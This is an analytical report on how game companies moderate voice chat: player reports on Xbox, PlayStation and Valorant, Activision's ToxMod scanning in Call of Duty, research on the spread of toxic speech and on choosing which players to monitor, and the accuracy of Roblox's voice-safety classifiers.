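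The calculation also treats each listener as the only one. A Valorant player has four teammates. If Activision counted listeners, and each teammate independently had a one-in-five chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reported would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. The bystander effect probably makes the real chance lower. With only one listener, the chance is at most one in five.

### How much there is to review

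Short clips make human review practical. By May 2024 players had captured 138,000 voice records on Xbox, according to Xbox (2024). At 60 seconds each, one person could listen to them all in 2,300 hours, a little over a year of full-time work. Reviewers would need more time to replay clips and decide on penalties, but the total would still be far less than the hours of talk on Roblox in a single day. The total is small partly because players leave much of the abuse unreported.

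Xbox also said that 98 percent of players who received a strike after a voice report had no later penalty. This is encouraging, but a later penalty generally depended on somebody noticing and reporting a new offence, so some of these players may have reoffended without being caught.

Riot's workload is harder to judge. The company warned or banned 500,000 Valorant players in 2024, according to Inverse, but that count may include offences other than voice abuse. When Riot announced tougher penalties, it also planned to enlarge the teams that review behaviour by hand because it expected more reports, according to PC Gamer.

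### False and malicious reports

Sony warned before the PlayStation 5 went on sale that some reports "won't be valid". Xbox players filed 39 million reports of all kinds in 2025, but only 3.7 million resulted in restrictions on content or accounts, according to Pure Xbox's *Xbox Reveals Safety Data For 2025* (2026). Spam accounted for 1.7 million of these, and bullying and harassment for 371,000.

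The other 35 million reports are not necessarily lies, because several players may report the same person, and some players report remarks that are unpleasant but within the rules.

A group can also file false reports together to get someone banned. Xbox guards against this by requiring its staff to confirm a violation before penalising anyone, and it promises that "no volume of inaccurate reports results in an enforcement". A recording also helps an innocent player, whose case no longer depends on hostile witnesses' accounts.

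Modulate's *Tackle Toxicity Faster with ToxMod’s User Report Correlation* includes the objection that players can manipulate clips, strip them of context or use them to retaliate. Signing or locking clips largely prevents manipulation. Missing context is harder to fix. An Xbox player could insult someone, wait a minute, and capture only the furious reply. Sony's extra ten seconds on either side of a clip give some protection against this, but Riot's recording of the whole match gives much more.

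Sony also threatens to suspend players, temporarily or permanently, for false reports. Activision has a similar rule for Call of Duty, and Insider Gaming objected that the rule set no thresholds. Under such a rule, a player who isn't sure whether a remark broke the rules might not report it. Penalties should therefore apply only to deliberate abuse, such as repeatedly reporting a rival without cause.

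### Appeals

Xbox handled 332,000 appeals in 2025 and granted 26 percent of them, or about 86,000. In the first half of 2022, it received 151,000 appeals and reinstated the account in 6 percent of cases, according to GamesIndustry.biz. Clubhouse's reversal rate, by contrast, had fallen.

The increase may mean that Xbox made more mistakes, became more willing to correct them, or handled a different mix of cases. Both totals cover every kind of offence, and the earlier one predates voice reporting, so they don't measure how often reviewers misjudge a clip.

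Riot has the clearest policy for letting players challenge the evidence. In 2021 it said it would make the audio available to the penalised player before deleting it, and it now keeps such recordings for up to two years. On Xbox, a successful appeal also removes the strike, so a mistaken strike doesn't increase the player's next penalty.

### Whether the reporter hears back

Xbox tells players whether it acted on a voice report. Sony notifies them when they submit a report, when a moderator has reviewed it and when the company takes action. In February 2021, Riot began notifying players when their reports led to action, so players who don't get a notice can't be sure what happened to their report. By January 2024, Activision had begun thanking Call of Duty players for their reports but was still only planning to tell them the outcome.

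These notices could affect how many players report, since a player who never hears back has little reason to interrupt another game to file a report. None of the companies has published figures that would test this.

### Where the systems stand in 2026

PlayStation has barely changed its design. According to its support page in August 2026, players could still submit a 40-second clip from the last five minutes, and only on the PlayStation 5.

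Microsoft's tool also appears to be in use, since the ESA, the American games industry's trade association, still described it in the present tense in June 2026. However, Xbox (2026) did not mention voice reporting when it announced its latest transparency report in February. The most recent voice figure Microsoft is known to have published is the 138,000 records from 2024.

Valorant has changed the most. In 2021 Riot Games promised not to "actively monitor your live game comms". By January 2026 its support page mentioned both manual and automated reports, and said players would "automatically receive a comms restriction" if Riot's systems discovered abusive speech. A player can now apparently lose voice chat without anyone having complained. *VALORANT Patch Notes 12.00* (2026) also announced firmer and earlier penalties for frequent or severe voice offences, and an indicator that warns players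 when they are close to a penalty.

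## Call of Duty: scanning voice chat with software and human moderators

Since August 2023, Activision has scanned voice chat in Call of Duty with Modulate's ToxMod, and human moderators review what the software flags. Players can therefore lose voice chat even if nobody reports them.

The game's official blog, Call of Duty (2023), announced a trial of voice chat scanning in North America from August 30, covering English speech in Modern Warfare II and Warzone. On November 10, when Modern Warfare III came out, Activision extended the scanning to the rest of the world except the Asia-Pacific region and added Spanish and Portuguese. French and German followed in October 2024. In Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025), published in November, Activision said it would soon add Italian and cover Australia and New Zealand.

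### From cheap checks to close analysis

*Hearing the Problem* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2025) quotes Mike Pappas, Modulate's chief executive, as saying that an hour of audio costs as much to process as millions of tokens, or word fragments, of text. ToxMod therefore starts with a cheap check and analyses further only the conversations that look suspicious. Modulate calls ToxMod's three stages triage, analysis and escalation.

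During triage, ToxMod checks live audio for early signs of trouble. Pappas's examples include shouting, crying, a player who goes unusually quiet, and an adult stranger drawing a young child into a one-to-one conversation. According to Pappas, it does not record or transcribe every word at this stage.

If triage finds a warning sign, ToxMod examines the conversation more closely. According to Modulate, this analysis covers slang, tone of voice, cultural references and the exchange between the players, to distinguish harassment from competitive banter. "I'm going to kill you" would be alarming in most conversations but is routine in a shooting game.

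Accounts differ on whether ToxMod uses a transcript. Olaizola Rosenblat describes it as analysing sound directly instead of transcribing it. *How do the effects of toxicity in competitive online video games vary* (Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez, 2025) lists transcribed content among ToxMod's inputs, along with volume, emotion and intention. Both accounts could be right if transcription starts only after triage.

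Olaizola Rosenblat illustrates the process with an invented case. A recruiter for a white supremacist group flatters a 13-year-old, introduces coded conspiracy theories, and reads out a link to a private Discord server to avoid text filters. No single remark is strong evidence, but ToxMod flags the combination of an age gap, increasingly extreme language and an attempt to move the child to another platform.

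That describes how the software is supposed to work, but it isn't evidence that the software catches such recruiters. Morrier and colleagues list six categories that ToxMod detected in Call of Duty in late 2023, and grooming is not among them. The six are cultural hate speech, sexual hate speech, violent speech, vulgar sexual remarks, adult language and "audio assaults".

Triage also limits what the later stages can find. If someone says a slur calmly and the target doesn't react, the software may not select the audio for further analysis.

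Modulate says ToxMod works in real time. According to a customer story published by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, Modulate can return its results in less than 40 seconds. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute could say another 100 words in that time. The figure covers only the software, so any human review adds to the delay before a penalty.

### The moderators' queue

At the third stage, ToxMod sends Activision the cases that are very likely to break the rules. It gives each one a category and a severity rating so moderators can start with the worst. Pappas told GamesIndustry.biz, in remarks repeated by Digital Trends, that the aim was to find "the worst, most urgent harms" in a large volume of material.

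Ranking uses moderators' time well, but some cases may never reach the front of the queue. A player who makes small sexist remarks in every match could do a lot of harm without ever producing a severe clip.

Activision decides on the penalties. According to the January 2024 Call of Duty progress report, the company can mute offenders in voice and text chat and restrict other social features, with further restrictions if they reoffend.

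It is less clear whether a person approves each penalty before it takes effect. VG247's *Activision is turning to AI to make your Call of Duty matches* quotes Activision's statement that the system "only submits reports". In Olaizola Rosenblat's invented case, however, the system temporarily restricts the recruiter while a moderator is still reviewing the clip. The January 2024 report says that global mutes follow when the system "detects a violation" and doesn't mention a moderator at that point.

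Activision penalised more than two million accounts for voice offences in about the first five months, or roughly 13,000 a day. Its progress reports don't give the size of the moderation team, but if a moderator spent two minutes on each account, the work would take about 440 hours a day, or 55 people working eight-hour shifts. A large publisher could afford that, though the estimate leaves out clips that moderators reviewed and dismissed.

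Players can still file reports, which can catch abuse that ToxMod misses. In November 2025 Activision said it would soon confirm receipt of each report immediately and send a second notice after reviewing it.

### What players know and whether they can refuse

Activision tells players that voice moderation will help it act on bad behaviour that nobody has reported. A post on the forum Sameteem quotes the company as saying that it monitors and records voice chat only "for the express purpose of moderation", and that it looks for harm rather than specific keywords. New players must acknowledge the code of conduct when they first start the main multiplayer modes.

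Players can't use voice chat without being scanned, as **Activision Rolls Out Beta Version Of Its Call Of Duty Voice Chat** noted during the trial. Activision advises anyone who objects to turn off voice chat. Press Start, an Australian games site, took this as a diplomatic way of telling abusive players to keep quiet, but players who aren't abusive may also object to being monitored. Olaizola Rosenblat points out that voice chat is often "effectively non-optional" in a fast team game because players need it to coordinate.

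Modulate says that ToxMod doesn't identify speakers by their voices or create voiceprints. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' policies, found Activision's privacy policy ambiguous about how long the company keeps voice data and whether people review it. Riot, by contrast, publishes specific retention limits for Valorant. Grand Theft Auto Online also uses Modulate, but Rockstar Games' *Voice Chat Moderation in Grand Theft Auto Online FAQ* (2026) is only slightly more informative than Activision's policy, saying that Rockstar may keep some audio "for a limited period".

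### The published results

Activision and Modulate have reported several large improvements, but the figures cover different games and periods and use different measures. The exposure figures include only abuse that ToxMod detected.

| Result | Game and region | Period | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure down 25% | Modern Warfare II and Warzone, North America | Trial from August 30, 2023, about two months | Players without active moderation |
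| Retention up 28% | Same trial | Same trial | Venues without voice moderation |
| Players hearing severe abuse down about 50% | Modern Warfare III, worldwide except Asia-Pacific | November 2023 to January 2024 | None |
| Repeat offenders down 8% month over month | Modern Warfare III, same regions | To January 2024 | None |
| More than 2 million accounts penalised | Modern Warfare II and III, and Warzone | August 2023 to January 2024 | None |
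| Exposure down 43% | Call of Duty voice chat, same regions | January to October 2024 | None |
| Repeat offenders down 67% | Modern Warfare III and Warzone, same regions | June to October 2024 | None |

Other publications have mixed up some of these figures. GamesBeat's *How ToxMod’s AI impacted toxicity in Call of Duty voice chat* attributes the 50 percent fall to the North American trial and the 25 percent fall to Modern Warfare III. Modulate reverses the two, and Activision's own report supports Modulate. Olaizola Rosenblat's case study dates the 50 percent fall to August through October in one passage and to the period after Modern Warfare III's launch in another, and the second date matches Activision's. The same case study gives the trial's effect on exposure as 25 to 33 percent, so 25 percent is the lower end of that range.

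MMO Fallout's *Activision Publishes Anti-Toxicity Update For CoD* (2024) measures the 43 percent fall from June 2024, but the Call of Duty progress report of October 2024 measures it from January. In June, Activision changed how it enforced the rules, and the 67 percent fall in repeat offenders is measured from that month.

Modulate writes that ToxMod helped moderators act against "up to 2 million accounts", but Activision earlier wrote "more than 2 million". Activision issued the penalties, so its wording is more likely to be accurate.

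In the trial's control group, at least 25 percent of Modern Warfare II players heard severe sexual or racial harassment, a figure separate from the 25 percent fall in exposure. But Morrier and colleagues put the chance of hearing toxic speech in any one Modern Warfare III match below 0.1 percent. At 0.1 percent a match, a player would need about 290 matches to have a 25 percent chance of hearing any. Some players play that many in two months, but most surely don't. The two results may differ partly because the games differ and some of the researchers' exposure data was missing, but Activision or Modulate may also have changed what counted as an offence.

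Activision has continued to report improvements. Between December 2024 and November 2025, repeat offence rates fell by more than 43 percent in Black Ops 6 and by 38 percent in Warzone. In September 2026 it announced a fall of about 40 percent in Black Ops 7 and Warzone, but accounts differ on what fell. Kicevski (2026), in *Call of Duty Reports About 40% Less Harmful Voice Chat Exposure*, describes it as exposure to harmful voice chat, while GamerHeadlines' *Activision* (2026) describes it as harmful interactions. These would be different measures, because a whole team can hear one remark.

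The successive falls in exposure of 50, 43 and 40 percent can't be combined into a total drop since 2023, because the first figure covers only severe abuse and each new game starts with a different mix of players.

### How far to trust them

Activision and Modulate both benefit from these results, and outsiders can't check them against the recordings.

A deeper problem is that ToxMod both triggers the penalties and measures their success. Suppose players hear 1,000 abusive remarks a week and ToxMod catches 600. If offenders then adopt slang that it doesn't recognise and it catches only 450, measured exposure falls by 25 percent even though players hear just as much abuse. Conversely, if Modulate improves the software, it will catch more of the abuse, and a real fall may look smaller than it is.

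The North American trial deals with part of this problem. ToxMod scanned both groups, but moderators acted on its findings in only one, so any change in the software should have affected both about equally. However, only the players who faced penalties had a new reason to disguise what they said. The trial is still much better evidence than the later figures, which compare one period with another. Exposure could fall after a game's launch because the rowdiest players move on or because people play less.

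The 28 percent rise in retention also comes from the trial. Olaizola Rosenblat gives no starting rate, so the rise could be from 5 to 6.4 percent or from 50 to 64 percent. The case study calls the trial's data "unequivocal", which is too strong for two companies' summary of their own experiment. Modulate's *Prosocial Voice in Call of Duty®: Warzone™*, a study of friendly speech between December 2025 and February 2026, is more careful. It found that 77 percent of players who spoke supportively went on to another match in the same session, but it labelled the result correlational.

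Longer mutes would reduce repeat offending even if nobody's attitude changed, because a muted player can't commit another voice offence. Activision's 8 percent figure for repeat offending could also mean either a single monthly fall or a fall of 8 percent every month, which would compound to about 34 percent over five months.

In August 2023 Activision reported that only 20 percent of players had not reoffended after a first warning. In October 2024 it reported that 80 percent of players penalised for voice offences had not reoffended in July. The two figures may be compatible, despite the apparent large change, if the second covers only July. If 80 percent of offenders avoid reoffending in any given month, and each month is independent of the last, only 21 percent will have avoided it for seven months.

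Activision reported that social media mentions of disruptive play, a measure that doesn't depend on ToxMod, fell by 46 percent in early 2025 compared with the previous five months. But those five months included the launch of Black Ops 6, when people were probably posting more about the game in general.

Activision also reported 16 million warnings and penalties since that launch, more than double the number two years earlier, and presented that total as a sign of progress. The total covers text and usernames as well as voice. It could have risen because detection improved, ToxMod covered more languages, or players misbehaved more.

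### Whether penalties change behaviour

Better evidence on penalties comes from early 2023, before Activision adopted ToxMod. *Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games* (Li, Kocielnik et al., 2024) studied Modern Warfare II players whom moderators eventually punished after a report. About half of these players had committed voice offences. The research team included researchers from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and Activision.

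The researchers couldn't let a random set of offenders go unpunished, so they compared players whom moderators punished on the day of the report with players who waited at least a week for punishment. They used the second group's behavior during that week to see how offenders behave without punishment. They then adjusted for differences in the players' in-game performance, such as scores and accuracy.

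Punishment reduced disruptive behaviour by up to 70 percent, but disruptive players also played up to 12 percent fewer matches a day. In a second comparison, punishment within three days worked better than punishment after a week or more.

The study measured disruptive behaviour by the number of reports a player received per match. Some of the punished players had lost voice chat, so nobody could report them for speaking. Moderators may also have dealt with the worst cases first, and the adjustment did not account for the severity of each offence. The advantage of quick punishment is plausible, but the 70 percent probably includes some offenders who couldn't talk.

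### What toxic speech does to other players

Activision also needed to know how much abuse reduces play. Players who hear abuse may take a break from the game, but simply comparing them with players who don't hear it can't show that the abuse caused the break. A humiliating defeat might make one player swear and another log off. Friends who enjoy insulting each other may also choose to play together.

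Morrier and colleagues tried to distinguish cause from coincidence using 56 million records from Modern Warfare III, each covering one player in one match. The records came from Team Deathmatch, the game's most popular multiplayer mode, between November 10 and December 10, 2023. The researchers counted a player as toxic in a match if ToxMod flagged at least one of that player's remarks.

Their method, called an instrumental variable, relied on the other players' histories. Suppose Ana meets Ben in a match. The researchers looked at how often ToxMod had flagged Ben in earlier matches that Ana wasn't in. That history can't reflect anything that happened in the current match or between the two of them, but it helps to predict whether Ana will hear abuse. The researchers used such histories to predict each player's exposure, then tested whether players behaved differently from their own average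 when their predicted exposure was higher.

The table gives the estimated effect of one other player's toxic speech. The first figure in each pair applies when the listener's team wins and the second when it loses.

| Who was toxic | Extra hours before the listener's next match | Rise in the chance that the listener is toxic too, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent | 24 / 61 | 5 / 14 |
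| Any teammate | 17 / 16 | 8 / 9 |
| A teammate from another party | 23 / 18 | 2 / 2 |
| A teammate from the listener's own party | No significant effect | 60 / 69 |

A party is a group of players who have chosen to play together. The study's summary table reverses the win and loss figures for the spread of toxic speech within parties, so the table here follows the study's regression estimates.

The delays are large compared with the usual gap between matches, which averages about four hours. That average includes both players who continue immediately and players who return the next day or later. If one in ten listeners stayed away for an extra 25 days and the rest carried on as usual, the average delay would rise by 60 hours, so the result doesn't mean that a typical player stays away for an extra two and a half days.

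Toxic speech spread most among friends, although it didn't significantly delay their return to the game. Morrier and colleagues suggest that players in a party often join in abuse aimed at somebody else. A company that wanted to stop abuse from spreading would start with parties, while one that cared only about keeping players would put abuse from opponents first and might ignore abuse within parties.

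These estimates assume that toxic players affect others only through their toxic speech, which is an assumption nobody can fully test. Someone with a long record of abuse may also sabotage teammates or send insulting text messages. The detector could also exaggerate the spread of toxicity. If one player's shouting leads ToxMod to examine a conversation closely, it may be more likely to flag the other players in that conversation.

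Technical problems also left 34.6 percent of the flagged remarks without data on who heard them. The researchers found similar patterns of exposure before the problems began and in a complete sample from March and April 2024, so the gaps probably didn't create the results. *Uncovering the Viral Nature of Toxicity in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez, 2024) applied a similar method to teammates in Warzone.

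### Choosing whom to monitor

Even with cheap triage, a company may not be able to afford to scan every player in every match. *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2025) presents an algorithm that decides at the start of each match which players' speech to monitor until the match ends.

They treated this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of machines has to try several to learn which pays best, but every try on a bad machine wastes money. A contextual bandit algorithm also uses information available before each choice.

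The algorithm receives a reward of 1 for finding a toxic player and loses a fixed amount, *c*, each time it monitors someone. It therefore gains 1 − *c* for monitoring a toxic player, loses *c* for monitoring a harmless one, and gets nothing if it doesn't monitor. On average, monitoring increases the reward when the chance of toxic speech is greater than *c*. Setting *c* at 0.001 means that finding one toxic player is worth up to 1,000 checks.

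The algorithm estimates that chance from eight inputs, all available before play begins:

- the player's skill level
- the average skill difference between the player and the opponents
- the average skill difference between the player and the teammates
- whether any teammates belong to the player's party
- what share of the teammates belong to it
- how many matches the player has played in the current session
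- how many reports others have filed against the player in the last 24 hours
- how many reports the player has filed in the last 24 hours

Playing with a party had the strongest association with toxic speech. With the other inputs held equal, it multiplied the odds by about 4.8. Each recent report against a player multiplied them by about 1.3. Friends may encourage each other, but they probably also talk more, which gives ToxMod more speech to flag.

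#### Exploring and exploiting

When a game has just come out, the algorithm has no data to estimate these chances from. If it monitored only the players who already looked risky, it might never collect the data to show that another kind of player was worse. It therefore has to explore as well as exploit, monitoring some players mainly to gather data about them and others because existing data suggests they are risky.

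The researchers used an existing method called LinUCB, short for linear upper confidence bound. It monitors a player when:

estimated chance + *δ* × standard error > *c*

The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is, and *δ* sets how much the operator values learning. The full rule is *x*′*θ̂* + *δ*√(*x*′(*X*′*X* + *I*)⁻¹*x*) > *c*, where *x* contains the player's eight inputs and *X* contains the inputs for everyone monitored so far. The weights are *θ̂* = (*X*′*X* + *I*)⁻¹*X*′*y*, where *y* records whether ToxMod flagged each of those players. This is ridge regression, a form of linear regression in which the added identity matrix, *I*, keeps the weights from becoming extreme when data is scarce.

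Suppose *c* is 0.001 and *δ* is 2. One player's estimated chance of toxic speech is 0.0013, with a standard error of 0.0001. The total is 0.0013 + 2 × 0.0001 = 0.0015, which is above *c*, so the algorithm monitors that player because toxic speech is relatively likely.

A second player belongs to a group about which little is known, with an estimate of 0.0004 and a standard error of 0.0004. The total is 0.0012, so the algorithm monitors this player too, although it will probably find nothing. A third player has the same estimate but a standard error of 0.0001. The total is 0.0006, so the algorithm does not monitor this player.

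The algorithm updates its weights once a day. As data accumulates, the standard errors shrink and it explores less.

#### What the algorithm caught

Morrier and colleagues tested LinUCB on 207 million records from the first month of Modern Warfare III, each covering one player in one match. ToxMod had already scanned all of them, so the researchers could simulate monitoring only some and count what each algorithm would have found.

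They compared LinUCB with two simpler algorithms that follow known offenders. The first monitors every player for a fixed number of matches, then only those it has caught at least once. The second monitors a random share of players and keeps monitoring anyone it catches. The second algorithm performed better than the first at almost every level of monitoring, and the table compares it with LinUCB. Monitoring players purely at random would catch a share of toxic cases about equal to the share of players monitored.

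| Share monitored | Caught by following known offenders | Caught by LinUCB |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 32% |
| 20% | 36% | 55% |
| 30% | 48% | 72% |
| 50% | 66% | 85% |
| 90% | 94% | 98% |

The advantage was greatest at 30 percent, where LinUCB caught 51.5 percent more toxic cases for the same amount of monitoring.

Suppose a company has a million cases, each consisting of one player in one match, and can monitor 300,000 of them. ToxMod flagged 0.0372 percent of such cases, so about 372 would be toxic. Random monitoring would find about 112 of these, following known offenders would find 177, and LinUCB would find 269. The company would adjust *c* until LinUCB chose roughly 300,000 cases.

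Doubling the budget to 600,000 checks would raise LinUCB's total to 331 toxic cases, so the second 300,000 checks would find only 62 more. A third 300,000 would add 33. Even in the first 300,000, the company would monitor more than 1,100 cases for each toxic one it found.

LinUCB probably did better partly because many offenders have no record. In the North American trial, about half of all voice offences came from first-time offenders, and an algorithm that follows known offenders can find those people only by chance.

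Morrier and colleagues conclude that toxic speech depends more on circumstances than on a small group of habitually abusive players, but their comparison doesn't quite establish this. One of LinUCB's inputs is the number of recent reports against the player, which is a clue to past behaviour. The algorithms compared with LinUCB also used players' histories crudely, treating one offence the same as fifty. A fairer test would compare LinUCB with an algorithm that has a detailed record of each player's past offences.

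The test also treated ToxMod's flags as the truth, so the algorithm caught 72 percent of the toxic cases ToxMod would have flagged if it had monitored everyone, not 72 percent of all abuse. Because the test replayed old matches, the algorithm's choices couldn't affect what players did next. In a live game, a player it caught might be muted before the next match.

Modulate's summary of the research makes two claims that the research doesn't support. Mark F. (2025), in *CalTech x Activision Research*, writes that updating the algorithm more than once a day added cost without clear benefit. Morrier and colleagues chose daily updates to save computing time, but they didn't report comparing them with more frequent ones. The summary also lists past moderation among the inputs, although the researchers left that for future work.

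Players could also direct monitoring at a rival by filing false reports, though moderators would act only if ToxMod found something. Because the algorithm receives the same reward for a vulgar joke as for an attempt to groom a child, it will favour groups of talkative friends and might rarely select an adult who plays alone to meet children. A larger reward for more serious offences would justify many more unsuccessful checks to find one such adult, provided that ToxMod could recognise the grooming.

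## Roblox: automatic warnings within seconds

In Call of Duty, ToxMod sends its findings to human moderators. On Roblox, a platform where users play games built by other users, software warns speakers without waiting for a person to listen.

Roblox opened voice chat in November 2021 to users who were at least 13 and had verified their age, according to Roblox Wiki's *Voice chat*. For the first two years, it relied mostly on people to find abuse. In the last quarter of 2023, it acted on 1.3 million pieces of voice chat for harassment, hate speech or extremism, according to Roblox's *California AB 587 Transparency Report*. Its software detected about 274,000 violations of those rules across all kinds of content, so the software found at most about a fifth of the voice cases. In January 2024, Roblox extended automatic warnings to all English-speaking users.

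### From sound to penalty

Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* describes the process in detail. A small detector first separates human speech from background noise, a step that cut the audio to analyse by about 10 percent. Roblox can analyse the speech on its servers because, unlike Discord, it doesn't encrypt conversations end to end.

An audio classifier then scores the speech in segments of up to 15 seconds. Roblox chose that length after finding that 75 percent of utterances were shorter. A longer segment would give the classifier more context but delay the warning.

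The classifier works directly on the audio and scores each segment separately for each kind of violation, because one remark can be both obscene and racist. The original categories were profanity, bullying, discrimination, dating, and "other", which covered rarer offences such as references to drugs or self-harm.

The fastest of the three models that Roblox compared during development took 50 milliseconds to process each second of sound, or 0.75 seconds for a full 15-second segment. Most of the delay before detection therefore comes from waiting for the segment to end. If a speaker talks for 15 seconds without a pause, a slur in the first second would be flagged after about 15 seconds, and one in the last second after less than two.

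A second model uses the classifier's results to select a consequence. The speaker first gets an on-screen notification that names the broken rule and offers an appeal. Further violations lead to time-outs and eventually the loss of voice chat. Roblox's *Safety Snapshot Avatar Moderation* (2026), published in January, still described voice moderation as notifications followed by time-outs. A month later, Roblox's *Safety Snapshot* (2026) announced chat time-outs of five minutes to several days. Previously, repeated minor offences in text chat had led to time-outs of at most 30 minutes.

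In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Roblox gives a different account, saying that it transcribes voice chat and then classifies the text. Its engineers had written that transcribing every conversation would be "prohibitively slow and resource intensive", and the classifier it publishes accepts only audio. The EU report may describe the method Roblox used to prepare training data rather than the live system, or Roblox may have added live transcription since. The difference matters for appeals because a reviewer could read a transcript.

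### Labels made by machine

To train the classifier, Roblox needed thousands of hours of speech in each language, with a label on every clip to show which rules it broke. It had almost none, and labelling that much by hand would have taken years. It did have a filter for text chat, so it built a pipeline that could label speech in weeks:

1. Software splits a recording wherever the speaker pauses.
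2. A publicly available speech recogniser transcribes each piece.
3. Roblox's text filter, which combines a language model with fixed rules, labels the transcript.

Roblox then attaches the label to the original sound. If the filter labels a transcribed insult as bullying, the classifier learns to associate the sound of that insult with bullying. After enough examples, it can work without the transcript, which makes it much cheaper to run.

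Consistent labelling errors do more damage than scattered ones, which are outweighed by the many correct examples in a large dataset. If the recogniser always mistakes a slur in one accent for a harmless word, every clip of that slur in that accent is labelled "no violation", and the classifier learns to ignore it.

Labels made from transcripts also miss volume and tone, which help determine whether speech is toxic, as Nandwana, He and colleagues write in *Voice Toxicity Detection Using Multi-task Learning* (2024).

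Roblox checked the results against smaller, human-labelled test sets, which it could build from its moderators' existing decisions on abuse reports. By April 2025 it was also training the classifier on human labels because, as Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* explains, labels based on transcripts "can't fully capture the nuances" of voice chat. The classifier learned from machine-labelled speech first, then human-labelled speech.

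Old labels can also become wrong when Roblox changes its rules. Its engineers therefore gave the model a separate output for the old rules, so it could still learn from older recordings without applying outdated standards.

#### Words and context

Machine labels work better for some offences than for others. In *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment*, Liu, Nandwana and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on 4,080 hours of machine-labelled English from Roblox and tested it on 493 hours labelled by people. They measured average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing scores about the percentage of violations in the test data.

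They also tried to teach the classifier more about meaning. A text model turned each transcript into a list of numbers that represented its content, and training pushed the classifier's own representation of the sound towards that list. The training minimised this combined loss:

*L* = *αL*(classifier) + (1 − *α*)*L*(text)

The first term penalises wrong labels and the second penalises a mismatch with the text. The best result came with *α* at 0.1, which put nine-tenths of the weight on matching the text. The finished classifier needed only audio as input.

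| Offence | Share of test audio | Average precision, sound and labels only | Average precision with text matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 64% | 93.8 | 95.4 |
| Racism | 11% | 66.3 | 77.3 |
| Bullying | 15% | 37.2 | 40.8 |
| Dating and sexting | 12% | 35.4 | 37.9 |

Profanity was so common in the test that random guessing would have scored about 64, which makes the classifier look better than it is. However, the classifier scored far higher on racism than on bullying, even though racism was slightly rarer. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because racism can often be identified from particular words, while bullying depends more on meaning.

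Two Roblox engineers told a games conference that a list of 50 keywords captures the "vast majority" of offences, according to PC Gamer's *Humans still surpass machines*. This is plausible for swearing and slurs, but if Roblox counted offences with tools trained using a text filter, the count would miss abuse that contains no obvious keyword.

### Three public versions

Roblox has published three versions of the classifier for other companies to use. *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) introduced the latest in June.

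| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2024 | April 2025 | June 2026 |
| Parameters | 94.6 million | 120.2 million | About 300 million |
| Languages | 1 | 8 | 30 |
| Training audio | 2,374 hours | Over 100,000 hours | About 300,000 hours |
| English recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 30.9% | 59.1% | 67.9% |

Version 1's results depended heavily on the test. Roblox reported an average precision of 94.48 percent on a set of clips in which about 57 percent contained violations. In the comparison Roblox published alongside version 2, version 1 caught less than a third of violations in English voice chat.

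Roblox says that version 3 has 14 percent higher recall and 5 percent higher precision than version 2 across the eight languages that both support. These are relative gains, weighted by how much Roblox users speak each language.

The technical sheets for the two versions are less encouraging for people who don't speak English. English recall rose by nearly ten points from the 58.2 percent listed for version 2, which is slightly below the announced 59.1. Reported recall fell in all seven other languages, including from 74.1 to 67.4 percent in German and from 57.7 to 49.5 percent in Japanese. Roblox may have used harder recordings for the newer tests, in which case the two sheets aren't comparable. A company that moderates German speech would need to test both versions before upgrading.

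Roblox runs a separate system on its own platform. It has 320 million parameters, scores eight kinds of violation and handles 10,000 requests a second at peak, up from about 2,000 in 2024. The public version 3 is about the same size, but its test results don't measure the internal system's accuracy.

Roblox says its internal system detects violations more accurately than human moderators do, but its technical posts give no accuracy figures for the moderators. At the conference, its engineers limited the claim to clear cases and said people were still better at borderline or rare cases.

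### What a 1 percent false-positive rate means

Suppose that 1 segment in 200 contains a violation. Then 500 of every 100,000 segments would contain violations and 99,500 would be harmless. Version 2 of the classifier, which has a recall of 59.1 percent, would catch about 296 of the 500. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it would also flag 995 harmless segments. Its precision would be 296 out of 1,291, or about 23 percent.

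In general, if *p* is the share of segments with violations, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The result depends heavily on *p*, as the table shows for the same classifier.

| Violations in 100,000 segments | Caught | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59 | 999 | 6% |
| 500 | 296 | 995 | 23% |
| 3,000 | 1,773 | 970 | 65% |

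The rate of 1 in 200 is an assumption, and the real rate could be higher. Roblox reported a precision of 63.9 percent for version 2 in English, on recordings that it said resembled its ordinary voice traffic. By the formula, about 3 percent of those segments contained violations. But the same calculation gives about 11 percent for the Italian recordings, which is implausibly high for ordinary conversation. Some of the test sets probably contained more violations than ordinary traffic does, so the 3 percent for English may also be too high.

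Checking all these flags by hand would be impractical. If the internal system also had a false-positive rate of 1 percent, then 10,000 mostly harmless requests a second would produce about 100 false flags a second. Listening to 15 seconds of audio for each would take 1,500 people working at once.

#### Why the first penalty is mild

Roblox can tolerate many false flags because one flag costs the speaker little. As an illustration, suppose that 1,000 people each speak for 20 segments, or about five minutes. Twenty of them break the rules in five segments each and the other 980 never do, so 1 segment in 200 is again a violation. If the classifier's errors are independent of each other, the flags fall like this:

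| | 20 offenders | 980 innocent speakers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | 20 | 178 |
| At least three flags | 14 | 1 |

If Roblox suspended people after one flag, nine in ten of those suspended would be innocent. If it instead warned people after the first flag and suspended them only after the third, 14 of the 15 people suspended would be offenders. The 178 innocent people would still see an undeserved warning, but they could ignore it and carry on talking. However, six offenders would escape suspension.

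Real errors aren't fully independent. If the classifier misinterprets someone's accent once, it will probably do so again. The repeated flags would then look like stronger evidence, and Roblox would treat an innocent person as a persistent offender.

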